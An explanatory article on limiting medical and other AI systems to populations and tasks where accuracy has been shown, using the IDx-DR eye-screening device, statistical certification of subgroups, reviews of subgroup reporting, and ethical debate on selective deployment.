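# Restricting AI deployment to populations and domains where competence is demonstrated

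## What it means to limit a model to where it has been shown to work

Restricting an AI system's deployment means letting it act only for the people, tasks and settings in which someone has tested it and found it works. Everyone else is served by a person or another tool, or goes without the service. Most of the written examples come from medicine, and one eye-screening system illustrates nearly all the parts of such a restriction.

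IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that high blood sugar does to blood vessels in the retina. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to come back in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed its sale in April 2018 and described it as the first device to give a screening decision that no clinician has to check (FDA, 2018).

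*Indications for Use*, Digital Diagnostics' current US label for its system, limits use to adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. Among other exclusions, clinics must not use it on patients who are pregnant, report blurred vision or floaters, or have had retinal surgery.

A system's *domain of use* is the set of people, tasks, inputs and settings for which it may act. An *exclusion* is a group, task or setting that a developer or regulator rules out in advance, such as pregnant patients. *Abstention* happens when the system accepts an individual case but gives no result. IDx-DR abstains when an algorithm that checks focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view finds the photographs too poor. In the trial that led to its authorisation, staff had three tries at taking adequate photographs, then used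 eye drops to widen the pupils and had three more, before the software returned "insufficient quality" as its final output. *Deferral* is passing an excluded or declined case to a person. Under IDx-DR's label, a patient with no result must be re-tested immediately or see an eye-care provider.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's results at ten primary care practices with those of expert readers, who had wider photographs and a second kind of scan. The system's maker, of which Abràmoff was a director, paid for the trial, though an outside contractor kept the software locked throughout. The experts completed a reading for 852 people, and the system gave a result for 819 of them, so its *coverage*, the share of cases on which it gives an output, was 96.1%. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics'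 *IDx-DR*, at one point counts 38 people without a result from the system instead of 33, which would make the coverage 95.6%.

Of the 819 people with a result, 198 had disease that called for a referral. The system flagged 173 of them and gave the other 25 a negative result. It also flagged 65 of the 621 people who had no such disease. In total, 90 of the 819 results were wrong, or 11%. The technical term for this error rate among the answered cases is *selective risk*.

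*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place. The 25 missed people are the clearest example, since they belonged to the intended population and their photographs had passed the quality check. Some of the risk also falls on the 33 people for whom the system declined to give a result. Ten of them had the disease, a proportion that Abràmoff and colleagues call comparable to the rate among people who got a result. A missing result is therefore not a sign of health, and declining to give one does not protect a patient if the clinic then sends them home without a referral.

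### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Take an invented system that is right in 95% of cases. Suppose that 90% of its cases come from one group, in which it is right 97% of the time, and the remaining 10% from another, in which it is right 77% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

In 1,000 cases the system makes 27 errors among the 900 people in the larger group and 23 among the 100 in the smaller one, which are error rates of 3% and 23%. A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy of 95% can't tell that the rates differ. That figure also depends on the share of each group. At a clinic that sees both groups in equal numbers, the same software is right 87% of the time.

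Excluding the smaller group cuts the error rate among answered cases to 3% and coverage to 90%. Whether it helps the 100 excluded people depends on what they get instead. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would make 10 errors where the system made 23, but one who is right 70% of the time would make 30. If nobody sees them, the exclusion improves the system's statistics without helping them.

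Performance gaps often start in the data. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) point out that performance can be materially worse for groups with few examples in the training set. One of their cases is the skin-disease model behind Google's DermAssist app. Its developers validated it on 4,146 samples, but only one came from the darkest of the six standard skin types, which is too few to estimate accuracy for that group. Google said it gathered more data before launch. *Selective deployment* means releasing a system for the groups it serves well while withholding it from groups it will probably serve badly or unpredictably. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare this with delaying the release and with releasing to everyone.

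In the eye-screening trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on the share of disease that the system caught. But only 12 of the 819 people were Asian, and at the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of those 12 would have had it. The label still lets clinics screen Asian patients. So even a carefully tested system can be allowed to act in a wider domain than the one where it has been shown to work.

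### Three reasons not to act

Three reasons can justify keeping a system away from a case, and each requires a different measure. Evidence may show that using the system on cases of that kind does harm, nobody may have tested it on them, or the particular case may be too uncertain to judge.

Known harm calls for a *contraindication*. US drug-labelling rules, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, reserve the term for situations in which "the risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit". In eye screening, pregnancy comes closest to this. The FDA excluded pregnant patients from IDx-DR screening because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy and the device is not meant to evaluate such fast-moving disease. The danger probably comes less from how the software reads the photograph than from the advice that follows a negative result, which is to return in 12 months. A more accurate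 classifier would not make that interval safe. UK government guidance on diabetic eye screening offers pregnant patients with diabetes a test at or soon after the first antenatal appointment and another after 28 weeks, with an extra test in between if the first finds early disease.

If a use is untested, a milder step than a contraindication is to leave it out of the product's *indications*, the uses named on the label for which the maker has shown that the product works. According to the FDA's summary, the application for IDx-DR used no existing clinical data to support use in children. The trial enrolled nobody under 22, but nothing in the summary suggests that the product fails in teenagers. Leaving younger patients off the label marks the use as unproven without calling it dangerous, and a trial in younger patients could change that. Using a product outside its indications is *off-label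 use*, whether or not a contraindication also forbids it. The drug-labelling rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, also lets the FDA require a label to state that evidence is lacking for a use that many people wrongly believe in.

A system may do well on average for patients within its domain of use but still be likely to make an error on a particular patient because of something about her case. When a case is too uncertain in this way, the remedy is for the system to abstain. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sources of this uncertainty. In *ambiguity*, the model cannot recover the right answer from the inputs, for instance because healthy and diseased cases overlap on everything it measures. More training data does not help with this kind of overlap, because the measurements lack the necessary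 information. In *novelty*, the case is too unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Schuster (2024), who calls such cases outliers, adds in *Abstaining Machine Learning* that people already expect human experts to admit ignorance rather than guess.

IDx-DR's quality check assesses only the photograph, not the diagnosis, so a sharp picture of a retina that is hard to diagnose still passes. A rule for withholding results can also exclude a group in practice without mentioning it. In the trial, 73 people lacked full results, either because the system gave no result or because the experts had no complete reading. Of these people, 48% had lenses that were clouded or impossible to grade, compared with 10% of the people with full results.

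A developer who relies on abstention to protect an untested group is trusting the system's confidence where nobody has checked it. A label that lists every untested group as a contraindication makes its real warnings harder to notice. Many of the contraindications on the IDx-DR label repeat the trial's exclusion criteria almost word for word. Blurred vision, for example, may be listed because a negative result would delay an examination the patient needs anyway, or because the trial excluded such patients. Both are probably true, but a clinic cannot tell from the list why blurred vision was included.

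### Where a restriction can sit

The label excludes pregnant patients, but a photograph of the retina is unlikely to reveal a pregnancy. The exclusion therefore works only if staff have read the label, ask patients whether they are pregnant and act on the answer.

The rule about poor photographs is on the label, but the software also enforces it, so an assistant who has never read the label still gets no result from a badly blurred picture. This is a much firmer barrier than the label alone, but software can act only on the information it receives. A developer could enforce the age limit with a date-of-birth field. Enforcing the pregnancy rule would require an on-screen question, and would again depend on an honest answer.

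Rules on who may obtain a product can also restrict its use. US law allows the sale of IDx-DR only by a physician or on a physician's order, and the FDA requires the maker of any device of this type to provide a training programme in taking and processing the images. Such rules would keep the system out of, for example, an unstaffed kiosk in a shopping centre, where nobody would be responsible for the referral. But they control only which clinics can get the system, so a hurried assistant at one of those clinics could still test a patient whom the label excludes.

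### Where the ideas come from

Thinking about abstention goes back to machines that read cheques. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, written at the office-machine maker Burroughs Corporation, dealt with the automatic reading of characters printed on business documents. Because print wears and reading devices add noise, the machine had to name the character or, in Chow's words, "reject if the data are ambiguous". Chow gave every outcome a penalty, with a higher one for a misreading than for a rejection and the lowest for a correct reading. The penalty could also vary by mistake. In the full paper, reprinted in Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow remarks that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how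 the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other when a system rejects optimally.

Exclusions draw more on drug labelling, which sorts patients into classes before anyone assesses the individual. The US labelling rule lists age, sex, other treatments and the state of the disease among the conditions that can put a patient at substantial risk from a drug.

The two traditions differ in what they assume is already known. Chow took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, and asked only what to do with the next character. Whoever writes a drug label must first establish which patients there is evidence about. For a group nobody has measured, the developer must first collect the statistics that Chow's method needs.

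## Testing competence group by group and task by task

Suppose that three of the Asian patients in the eye-screening trial had the disease and the system caught all three. A system that misses half of all cases would also catch all three one time in eight, so the result would prove very little. The number of patients needed depends on how good the system has to be and how large a risk of being misled by chance the developer will accept.

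### What a run without misses proves

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test catches. To show that a system's sensitivity in some group is at least 95%, a developer can calculate a *one-sided confidence bound*, the lowest sensitivity that is plausible given the test results. At 95% confidence, a value is implausible if a system with that sensitivity would do this well or better less than 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the concern is that the system may be worse than its test results suggest, not better. For error rates, the bound is the highest plausible rate.

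The arithmetic is easiest when the system misses nobody. If its true sensitivity is 95% and the patients are independent of each other, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5% at the 59th patient:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051, 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So the developer needs to test the system on 59 diseased patients from the group without missing any. One miss raises the requirement to 93 patients, and two raise it to 124. Detecting the disease in three out of three patients gives a lower bound of only 37%.

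People without the disease don't count towards the 59. If 1% of people have it, the developer must screen about 5,900 members of the group to find enough cases. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the developer recruits from the population at large, it must recruit about 118,000 people. Recruiting at clinics that already treat the group is much cheaper, but patients with a diagnosis may have more advanced disease than people found through screening.

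A developer who tests a good system on exactly 59 patients will also often fail to demonstrate its competence. A system with a true sensitivity of 97% gets through 59 patients without a miss only 17% of the time, and one with 99% does so 55% of the time.

### An adult-trained model at two new hospitals

Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine. In *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (2026), Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues trained a model to diagnose it using biopsy images from 8,421 adults at five UK centres. They then tested the model on 708 children at two hospitals that had supplied no training data. It detected the disease in 69 of the 86 children who had it (80.2%), compared with 89.3% of adults who had it. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop was due to age, because the hospitals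 and laboratory equipment also differed.

The model gives each child a probability of disease. When Jaeckle and colleagues set aside the cases between 10% and 65%, 604 children remained, and the model missed none who were ill. The published interval and error counts imply that 57 of the 604 had the disease, two short of 59. Keeping only the 467 most confident predictions removed errors of any kind, but it also left only about 12 ill children, which puts the lower bound on sensitivity at 78%.

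The filter also removed children with coeliac disease at a higher rate than those without it. By the same arithmetic, 29 of the 86 with the disease (about a third) fell into the uncertain range, compared with 12% of the others. A pathologist would still have to diagnose those 29 children.

Jaeckle and colleagues describe performance as consistent across hospitals, sexes and age groups. The data are too limited to support much confidence in this. The model caught nine of the ten sick children aged 1 to 5 (confidence interval 60% to 98%) and 20 of the 26 aged 6 to 10 (58% to 89%). A gap of 20 percentage points between the two age groups could easily go unnoticed.

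A new hospital is in effect another group to test, because it has its own scanners, staff and mix of patients. Southampton contributed 471 children, 31 of whom had the disease. A hospital with a similar mix would need biopsies from about 900 children to collect 59 cases. Few hospitals are likely to do this before using a product, so most will rely on results from elsewhere.

### Certifying many groups at once

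Testing many groups separately makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If fifty groups all sit exactly at the limit of acceptable performance and each test has a 5% chance of passing such a group, two or three will pass on average. Statisticians therefore control the *familywise* failure probability, the chance that even one group passes wrongly. The simplest way to keep that probability within 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the tests, so that each of the fifty groups must pass at the 0.1% level.

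Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, worked out what this costs. They consider a system that answers only when a confidence score clears a threshold, and they want a certificate for every group that at least 90% of the answers are right. In other words, selective risk must be no higher than 10%. The tester counts the answered cases in a group, *n*, and the errors among them, *E*. The group gets its certificate if a system with an error rate of exactly 10% would make *E* errors or fewer with probability no greater than γ, the group's share of the permitted 5%:

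P(Binomial(*n*, 0.10) ≤ *E*) ≤ γ

For a single group with 179 answered cases, the rule allows up to 11 errors, an observed error rate of 6.1%. The observed rate has to be well below 10% because some of the apparent success may be luck.

A developer can also use the rule to calculate the chance of passing before collecting any data. If the true error rate is *r* and the rule allows at most *e\** errors in *n* cases, that chance, which Priye and colleagues call *availability*, is P(Binomial(*n*, *r*) ≤ *e\**). With a true error rate of 5% and 179 cases, it is 81%. The table shows how many answered cases each group needs for an availability of at least 80% at the same error rate. The totals assume that every group supplies exactly the number it needs.

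| Groups to certify | Answered cases per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The amount of test data needed per group rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. The total still grows quickly, and it will be hard to collect enough data from rare groups.

How close a system is to the limit matters far more. If the true error rate in each of the fifty groups is 9% instead of 5%, the system still meets the target, but by one percentage point instead of five, and the number of cases needed per group rises from 450 to 13,407. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a margin one-fifth as wide takes at least 25 times as many cases to confirm. A developer in this position may do better to improve the model, or to have it decline more of the doubtful cases, than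 to collect more data.

### Merging groups or splitting them

A developer who is short of data can merge groups and certify them together. The hypothetical system from the previous section, with 50 errors in 1,000 cases, would easily get a certificate for 90% precision. The certificate would also cover the 100 cases from the smaller group, where 23% of the answers are wrong.

Testing the groups separately would expose this. But suppose the system's true error rate in the smaller group were 5%, well within the limit. With 100 cases and two groups to certify, the rule would allow four errors, and the system would pass for that group only 44% of the time. More often than not, patients in a small group would go without a system that works well for them because the test included too few of them.

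Priye and colleagues built a planner that merges groups into units, each of which needs a certificate. The developer fixes the number of units. The planner orders the original groups by estimated reliability, merges only neighbours, and searches for the grouping that puts the largest share of all cases under a certificate. They compared it in simulations with *support balancing*, which only evens out the amount of data in each unit.

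Given the true error rates, the planner raised certified coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Developers never have the true rates, and when the planner worked from estimates, the gain shrank to 0.5 points, partly because the grouping that looks best often has estimates that are too favorable by chance. Setting aside part of the planning data to choose among candidate groupings brought the gain back to 6.0 points. But the planner beat merging groups in random order by only 2.1 points on average, and its median advantage was zero. Most of the benefit came from choosing on fresh data, and very little came from how the planner merged groups.

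Giving groups close to passing a larger share of the permitted 5% added 1.1 points when the researchers worked from estimates. This gain is also modest, but it requires no merging.

Merging by reliability can also combine groups that have nothing else in common. When Priye and colleagues barred merges across subjects in a dataset of requests to conversational assistants, certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 points. In a further comparison under that restriction, on average at least six of the 18 subjects had no certified unit. They recommend keeping the boundaries of any group that matters for law or fairness. Restricted deployments also need recognizable groups for a practical reason, because clinic staff must be able to tell which group a patient belongs to, and they can't do that with a unit defined by similar error rates.

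Splitting sometimes increases coverage. A film recommender certified at 80% precision covered 65% of cases with one threshold for everyone and 79% with two groups, because each group could have a threshold that suited it. With more groups, the shortage of data eventually outweighed this benefit.

For all these certificates, the developer must fix the groups, the confidence score and the order in which to try thresholds before drawing the certification sample. The guarantee holds only while the cases the system handles in deployment resemble that sample.

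### What developers publish about subgroups

Few commercial products come with the numbers these calculations need. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 studies that tested radiology products on patients. Only 77 gave both results and patient numbers for groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to include such results.

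An overall figure leaves a lot of room for bad performance in a group. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to the same group. If overall sensitivity is *S* and the group makes up a share *x* of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

and zero if the formula gives a negative number. Walston and colleagues applied this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies. Women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. For a group forming 14% of patients, a typical share for Asian patients in these datasets, it could be zero. Nobody thinks that likely, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

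Even when researchers record which group each patient belongs to, they may have too few patients from a group to learn much about it. Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity to within about five percentage points requires 139 infected patients of each sex, or a study of about 2,800 people if 10% have tuberculosis. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they found, 14 were probably too small to compare men with women, which is one of the easiest comparisons to make.

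The public summaries that the FDA releases for authorised AI devices give a slightly better picture. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. They found that 130 described subgroup results or other work on fairness, and 174 described testing across several sites, patient cohorts or devices. By their count, the share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but these percentages exclude 586 summaries in which the first screening found nothing relevant. The 130 summaries are about 12% of all 1,105. Some manufacturers have surely run tests that they left out of the summary, but a hospital can't use those results to choose a product if it hasn't seen them.

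Japan's package inserts for radiology software contain even less. According to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, none of 20 approved products gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Three reported differences between makes of scanner. One, a lung-nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's.

The gap between permitted use and evidence is clearest for children. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) examined 876 devices and found 149 whose labels allow use in patients under 18. For 28 of these, the public documents reported validation data that included children. For 22, the manufacturer had used only adults, and for the other 99 the documents did not make clear whether children were included.

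Many AI medical devices have labels that don't specify an age range. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 952 entries in the FDA's list and found only 42 devices with a specific age range that included children. Another 102 had generic wording such as "all ages", and none of those listed a registered trial where a reader could check whether children took part. A further 565 did not mention age.

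In medical imaging, adult results mostly don't carry over to children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained models to children without changes. Performance was worse in 18 of them. For lung nodules, sensitivity was between 68% and 100% in adults and between 26% and 68% in children. Children aged two and under had the worst results. Some of the studies used the same patients, so the 20 are not fully independent, but the direction is clear enough that a developer should expect a drop until a test in children shows otherwise.

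### Groups that nobody recorded

The groups discussed so far are ones that someone thought to name. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalization* that the patients on whom a model fails may not correspond to groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, and often belong to an intersection of several categories. A model might work for women and for older patients overall but fail for older women scanned with one type of scanner.

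Testing every combination of patient group and camera soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three camera models make 120 combinations. Finding 59 patients with the disease for each would require 7,080 patients in total. At 1% prevalence, that means screening about 708,000 people, even if every combination were equally common. Some would be so rare that no study could find enough patients.

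Another approach is to let an algorithm look for the groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. When they grouped the images by recorded information such as sex, age, race, other findings and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by visual features and the model's predictions, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%.

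In the worst group, the model called almost every image positive, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Part of this gap comes from the method. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could put positive predictions in the same group, which would then contain few healthy patients whom the model had cleared. This doesn't explain every gap. Two groups in which many patients had tubes or other support devices had similar recorded characteristics, yet the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Nothing in the records explained the difference, though the 39% estimate was very uncertain.

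The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices distinguished the groups more strongly than demographic traits did. This makes exclusions easier to write, since a clinic can see at once whether an X-ray comes from the front or the side. A group with no recognisable feature is harder to exclude, because the developer can't describe it on a label and may have to rely on the software to identify its members. Either way, a developer who has found a weak group by searching through test results needs fresh data to certify performance in it, for the same reason that Priye and colleagues insist on fixing the groups in advance.

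### Testing a general model by task

A general-purpose model often needs to be tested task by task. Priye and colleagues tried their certificates on a 14-billion-parameter language model that chooses which software tool to call. They could certify all its traffic at a target of 70% precision, but almost none at 90%. A classifier that blocks abusive comments kept high coverage at 90%, so the same certification procedure can support automating one task but not another.

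A task also needs a definition of success, and average accuracy can be a poor one. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models on them several times.

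On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family of questions only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve every family when given several tries, so they had the ability but lacked reliability. Across all 18 models, the share of families a model could solve given several tries was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

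The consistent score is more relevant to a developer who lets a model act without a check. A user who sees the model read one sign correctly will expect it to read the next one, and a company that tests each task once may permit a task that the model fails one time in ten. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Someone restricting one of these models might start by requiring a human check on tasks that depend on counting or reading things in pictures.

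The scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. It also tests only single exchanges, not long sequences of actions in which one misread image can spoil every later step.

The exam also cannot certify a model task by task. It has 13 families of questions on following strict constraints and two on cause and effect. If each family counts as one independent trial, a perfect record would put the lower bound on the model's success rate at 79% for strict constraints and 22% for cause and effect. Rerunning the same questions would show whether the model answers them consistently, but would not add new cases of the task.

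## Choosing whether to exclude a group, delay the release or include everyone

A developer who tests a system group by group often has good evidence about some people and very little about others. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare *selective deployment*, which gives a system only to the groups it serves well, with two alternatives. Under *delayed deployment*, the developer withholds the system from everyone until it works well for all groups. Under *expedited deployment*, everyone gets it as soon as it works well for most people. They use two medical cases to argue that selective deployment is sometimes the right choice.

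### A tool for women and an app for skin

About 300,000 Americans develop breast cancer each year, and only about 3,000 of them are men. Men who develop it are 35% more likely than women to die of it. They also differ from women in their hormones and in how the disease first appears, which makes it hard to predict their outcomes from women's records.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge used the records of almost 1 million women with breast cancer to build a tool that predicts how a patient will fare under different treatments. They left men out of the training data and offered the tool only for women. With 3,000 male cases a year, the United States would need more than 300 years to produce as many records for men. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers chose correctly, because women benefited at once while men kept the care they already had. Extending the tool to men with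 so little data could have led them to the wrong treatment, and might have made the tool less accurate for women too.

DermAssist, a skin app that Google released in Europe in 2021 for people of every skin tone, is a harder case. In a 2020 study, its model did about as well as dermatologists and better than GPs and nurses. But only 46 of the 16,530 training samples came from people with the darkest skin type, and the model had to recognise 26 conditions, so for many of them it had no example on very dark skin.

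One of the conditions is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that about 100,000 Americans develop each year. There is one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned patients, and dark-skinned patients are typically diagnosed later and do worse. Too little is public to tell whether DermAssist has harmed dark-skinned users, so Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss what Google should have done if it did. Their answer depends on the kind of error the app makes. Its settings seem to produce many false alarms on dark skin. If those alarms send people to specialists who catch real cancers, the app may benefit dark-skinned users on balance, and everyone should have it, along with accuracy figures for each group. They favour excluding dark-skinned people only if the app would do them more harm than good.

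### The argument step by step

The case for selective deployment needs five premises:

1. The tool brings a large benefit to the group it serves well.
2. Used on the other group, it would do more harm than good.
3. The developer cannot fix this quickly, even by spending more.
4. People in the excluded group keep the care they had, so they are no worse off.
5. Benefits to worse-off people deserve extra weight, but not unlimited weight.

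Expedited deployment would help the majority but harm the other group, which rules it out. Ruling out delay requires the remaining premises, especially the one about weight, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His *Priority View* holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to worse-off people. Someone who cares only about the gap between two groups could close it by withholding the tool from the group it helps. Parfit's view gives no reason to do that, because it would leave some people worse off and nobody better off.

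In the melanoma example, there are 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned patient. Suppose a delay deprives each light-skinned patient of one unit of benefit. If the dark-skinned patient gains nothing from the delay, giving her benefit extra weight cannot justify it. If she gains one unit by getting a working version sooner, that unit would have to count more than 30 times as much as a light-skinned patient's to justify the delay. The case against delay therefore depends heavily on whether holding back the release would lead the developer to produce a version that works for dark-skinned patients sooner, which Vandersluis and Savulescu do not estimate.

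The first premise is also open to doubt. Goetz, Vandersluis and colleagues presented selective deployment to a medical computing audience in 2024, and Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) replied within months in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*. Developers usually base claims of benefit for the well-served group on tests during development, which are the easiest conditions a model will face. Gallifant and colleagues write that the true benefits "may be far from as great as they initially seem".

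On the public evidence, a rule that limits a system to groups with demonstrated benefit would have kept DermAssist from light-skinned users too. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that nobody has proved that the app benefits them, and no prospective clinical trial has tested it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin but dropped substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures.

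### Whether excluded people are really no worse off

On the day the software is released, excluded patients have the same doctors they had the day before. They could benefit if the software handles enough of the other patients' cases to shorten the wait for a specialist.

Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) argues in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* that excluding small groups, such as people with rare diseases, carries a longer-term risk, because the human expertise they still need may decline as algorithms take over everyone else's care. In the extreme case, software would handle every melanoma in light-skinned patients and leave specialists with about one case in 31. A trainee would then see far fewer melanomas of any kind before having to recognise one on dark skin. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum also lists "de-learning of clinical knowledge" among the risks in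 its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

A clinic can slow this decline. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* suggests that staff might handle a share of cases without the software, to keep up their skills and to check the AI against human performance. This helps patients in an excluded group only to the extent that skills practised on common cases carry over to theirs.

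Vandersluis and Savulescu want excluded patients to have cheaper and simpler access to human diagnosis than they have now, and the clinicians who see them to be better trained. Goetz and colleagues say that excluded people should go to an expert clinician so that they receive an equivalent standard of care. A developer can switch the software off for a group at almost no cost, but somebody has to pay for those clinicians. If nobody does, the premise that excluded people are no worse off may hold for only a few years.

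### Historic injustice and permanent exclusion

Medicine has historically mistreated dark-skinned patients but not men as a group, so many people would see an app restricted to light-skinned patients as a continuation of that mistreatment. Vandersluis and Savulescu respond that a hospital that turns dark-skinned people away from its emergency room could admit them tomorrow by changing its policy, whereas no policy can provide an accurate melanoma detector for dark skin if the data to build one do not exist.

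They also question whether the objectors are consistent. Men of African descent are more likely than white men to get breast cancer, and they too belong to a group with a history of injustice. Anyone who would delay every tool that fails such a group would have to withhold the Cambridge tool from women because it fails these men.

The emergency-room comparison holds only if the data could not be collected. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach these patients, and that Google, which they describe as a $1.5 trillion company, could presumably afford to try. By their figures, about 3,200 dark-skinned Americans develop melanoma each year. Showing 95% sensitivity takes 59 cases with none missed, less than 2% of a year's total. Patients with the very darkest skin make up only part of the 3,200, and training a model takes far more cases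 than testing one. Still, it is hard to believe that Google could not have run a proper test.

The choice also depends on why the model does worse for a group. Goetz and colleagues are more comfortable with exclusions based on a biological difference, such as sex in breast cancer, than with those based on social categories, which can perpetuate past injustice. Gallifant and colleagues add that a model may do worse for one race because of differences in how hospitals treat patients or process their data. A model that relies on such patterns may fail in a new hospital for patients of any race, so excluding one group would not fix the problem.

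Some developers instead design for the underserved group from the start. In the SkincAIr project, King's College London and African partners are building a phone app to help front-line health workers in Sub-Saharan Africa diagnose neglected tropical skin diseases (King's Health Partners, 2026).

Some groups may be excluded permanently. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this for populations too small to supply enough data, down to a single person with a unique condition. They argue that the main danger to such people is that a system will be used on them by accident. Where inclusion is possible but expensive, they say that giving priority to a disadvantaged group means collecting its data even when the return is poor, with government money if necessary. Their argument about very small groups is reasonable, but these are also the people Feldblyum Le Blevennec worries about, because they will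 always depend on human skill.

### A weaker incentive to build for everyone

A company that is allowed to sell a version for the majority, with only a vague promise to include others later, has less reason to spend money on those others. Vandersluis and Savulescu call this a major practical problem. They propose that regulators check that a staggered release has a sound scientific reason, and that the company has an adequate plan for the excluded group and carries it out on time.

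That is a large concession, because it makes the ethics of selective deployment depend on a regulator that enforces deadlines. The market has not filled the gap on its own, and newer studies of commercial radiology products are no more likely than older ones to report results by group. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (2026) argues for dividing the work explicitly, with developers producing representative evidence, regulators scrutinising performance by group and healthcare organisations considering equity when they buy.

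A regulator could go further and let the permission for the first group lapse if the developer misses the deadline for the second. This would put much of the same pressure on the developer as a delay, without making patients in the first group wait. But the developer has to believe the threat, and a regulator may hesitate to take a working tool away from a million women.

### Telling the groups apart, and doing so lawfully

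Selective deployment requires someone to decide which group a patient belongs to. Sex is fairly easy to determine, although Vandersluis and Savulescu note that trans women and very young women may also be too rare in breast cancer data for reliable predictions. Skin tone is harder to classify. Dermatologists commonly use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that it was never meant to be a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether repeated ratings agree. If they don't, an app that excludes the darker types could accept a patient one day and exclude her the next.

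A clinic cannot apply a rule based on race to a patient whose race has not yet been recorded. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) uses records of more than 5 million people to examine how late US practices enter this information.

Software that detects unfamiliar or uncertain cases could in theory identify which patients to exclude. Vandersluis and Savulescu doubt that it is reliable enough where the stakes are high, and Goetz and colleagues warn that it can fail on exactly the patients who need its protection. If no method of exclusion works, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the release for everyone.

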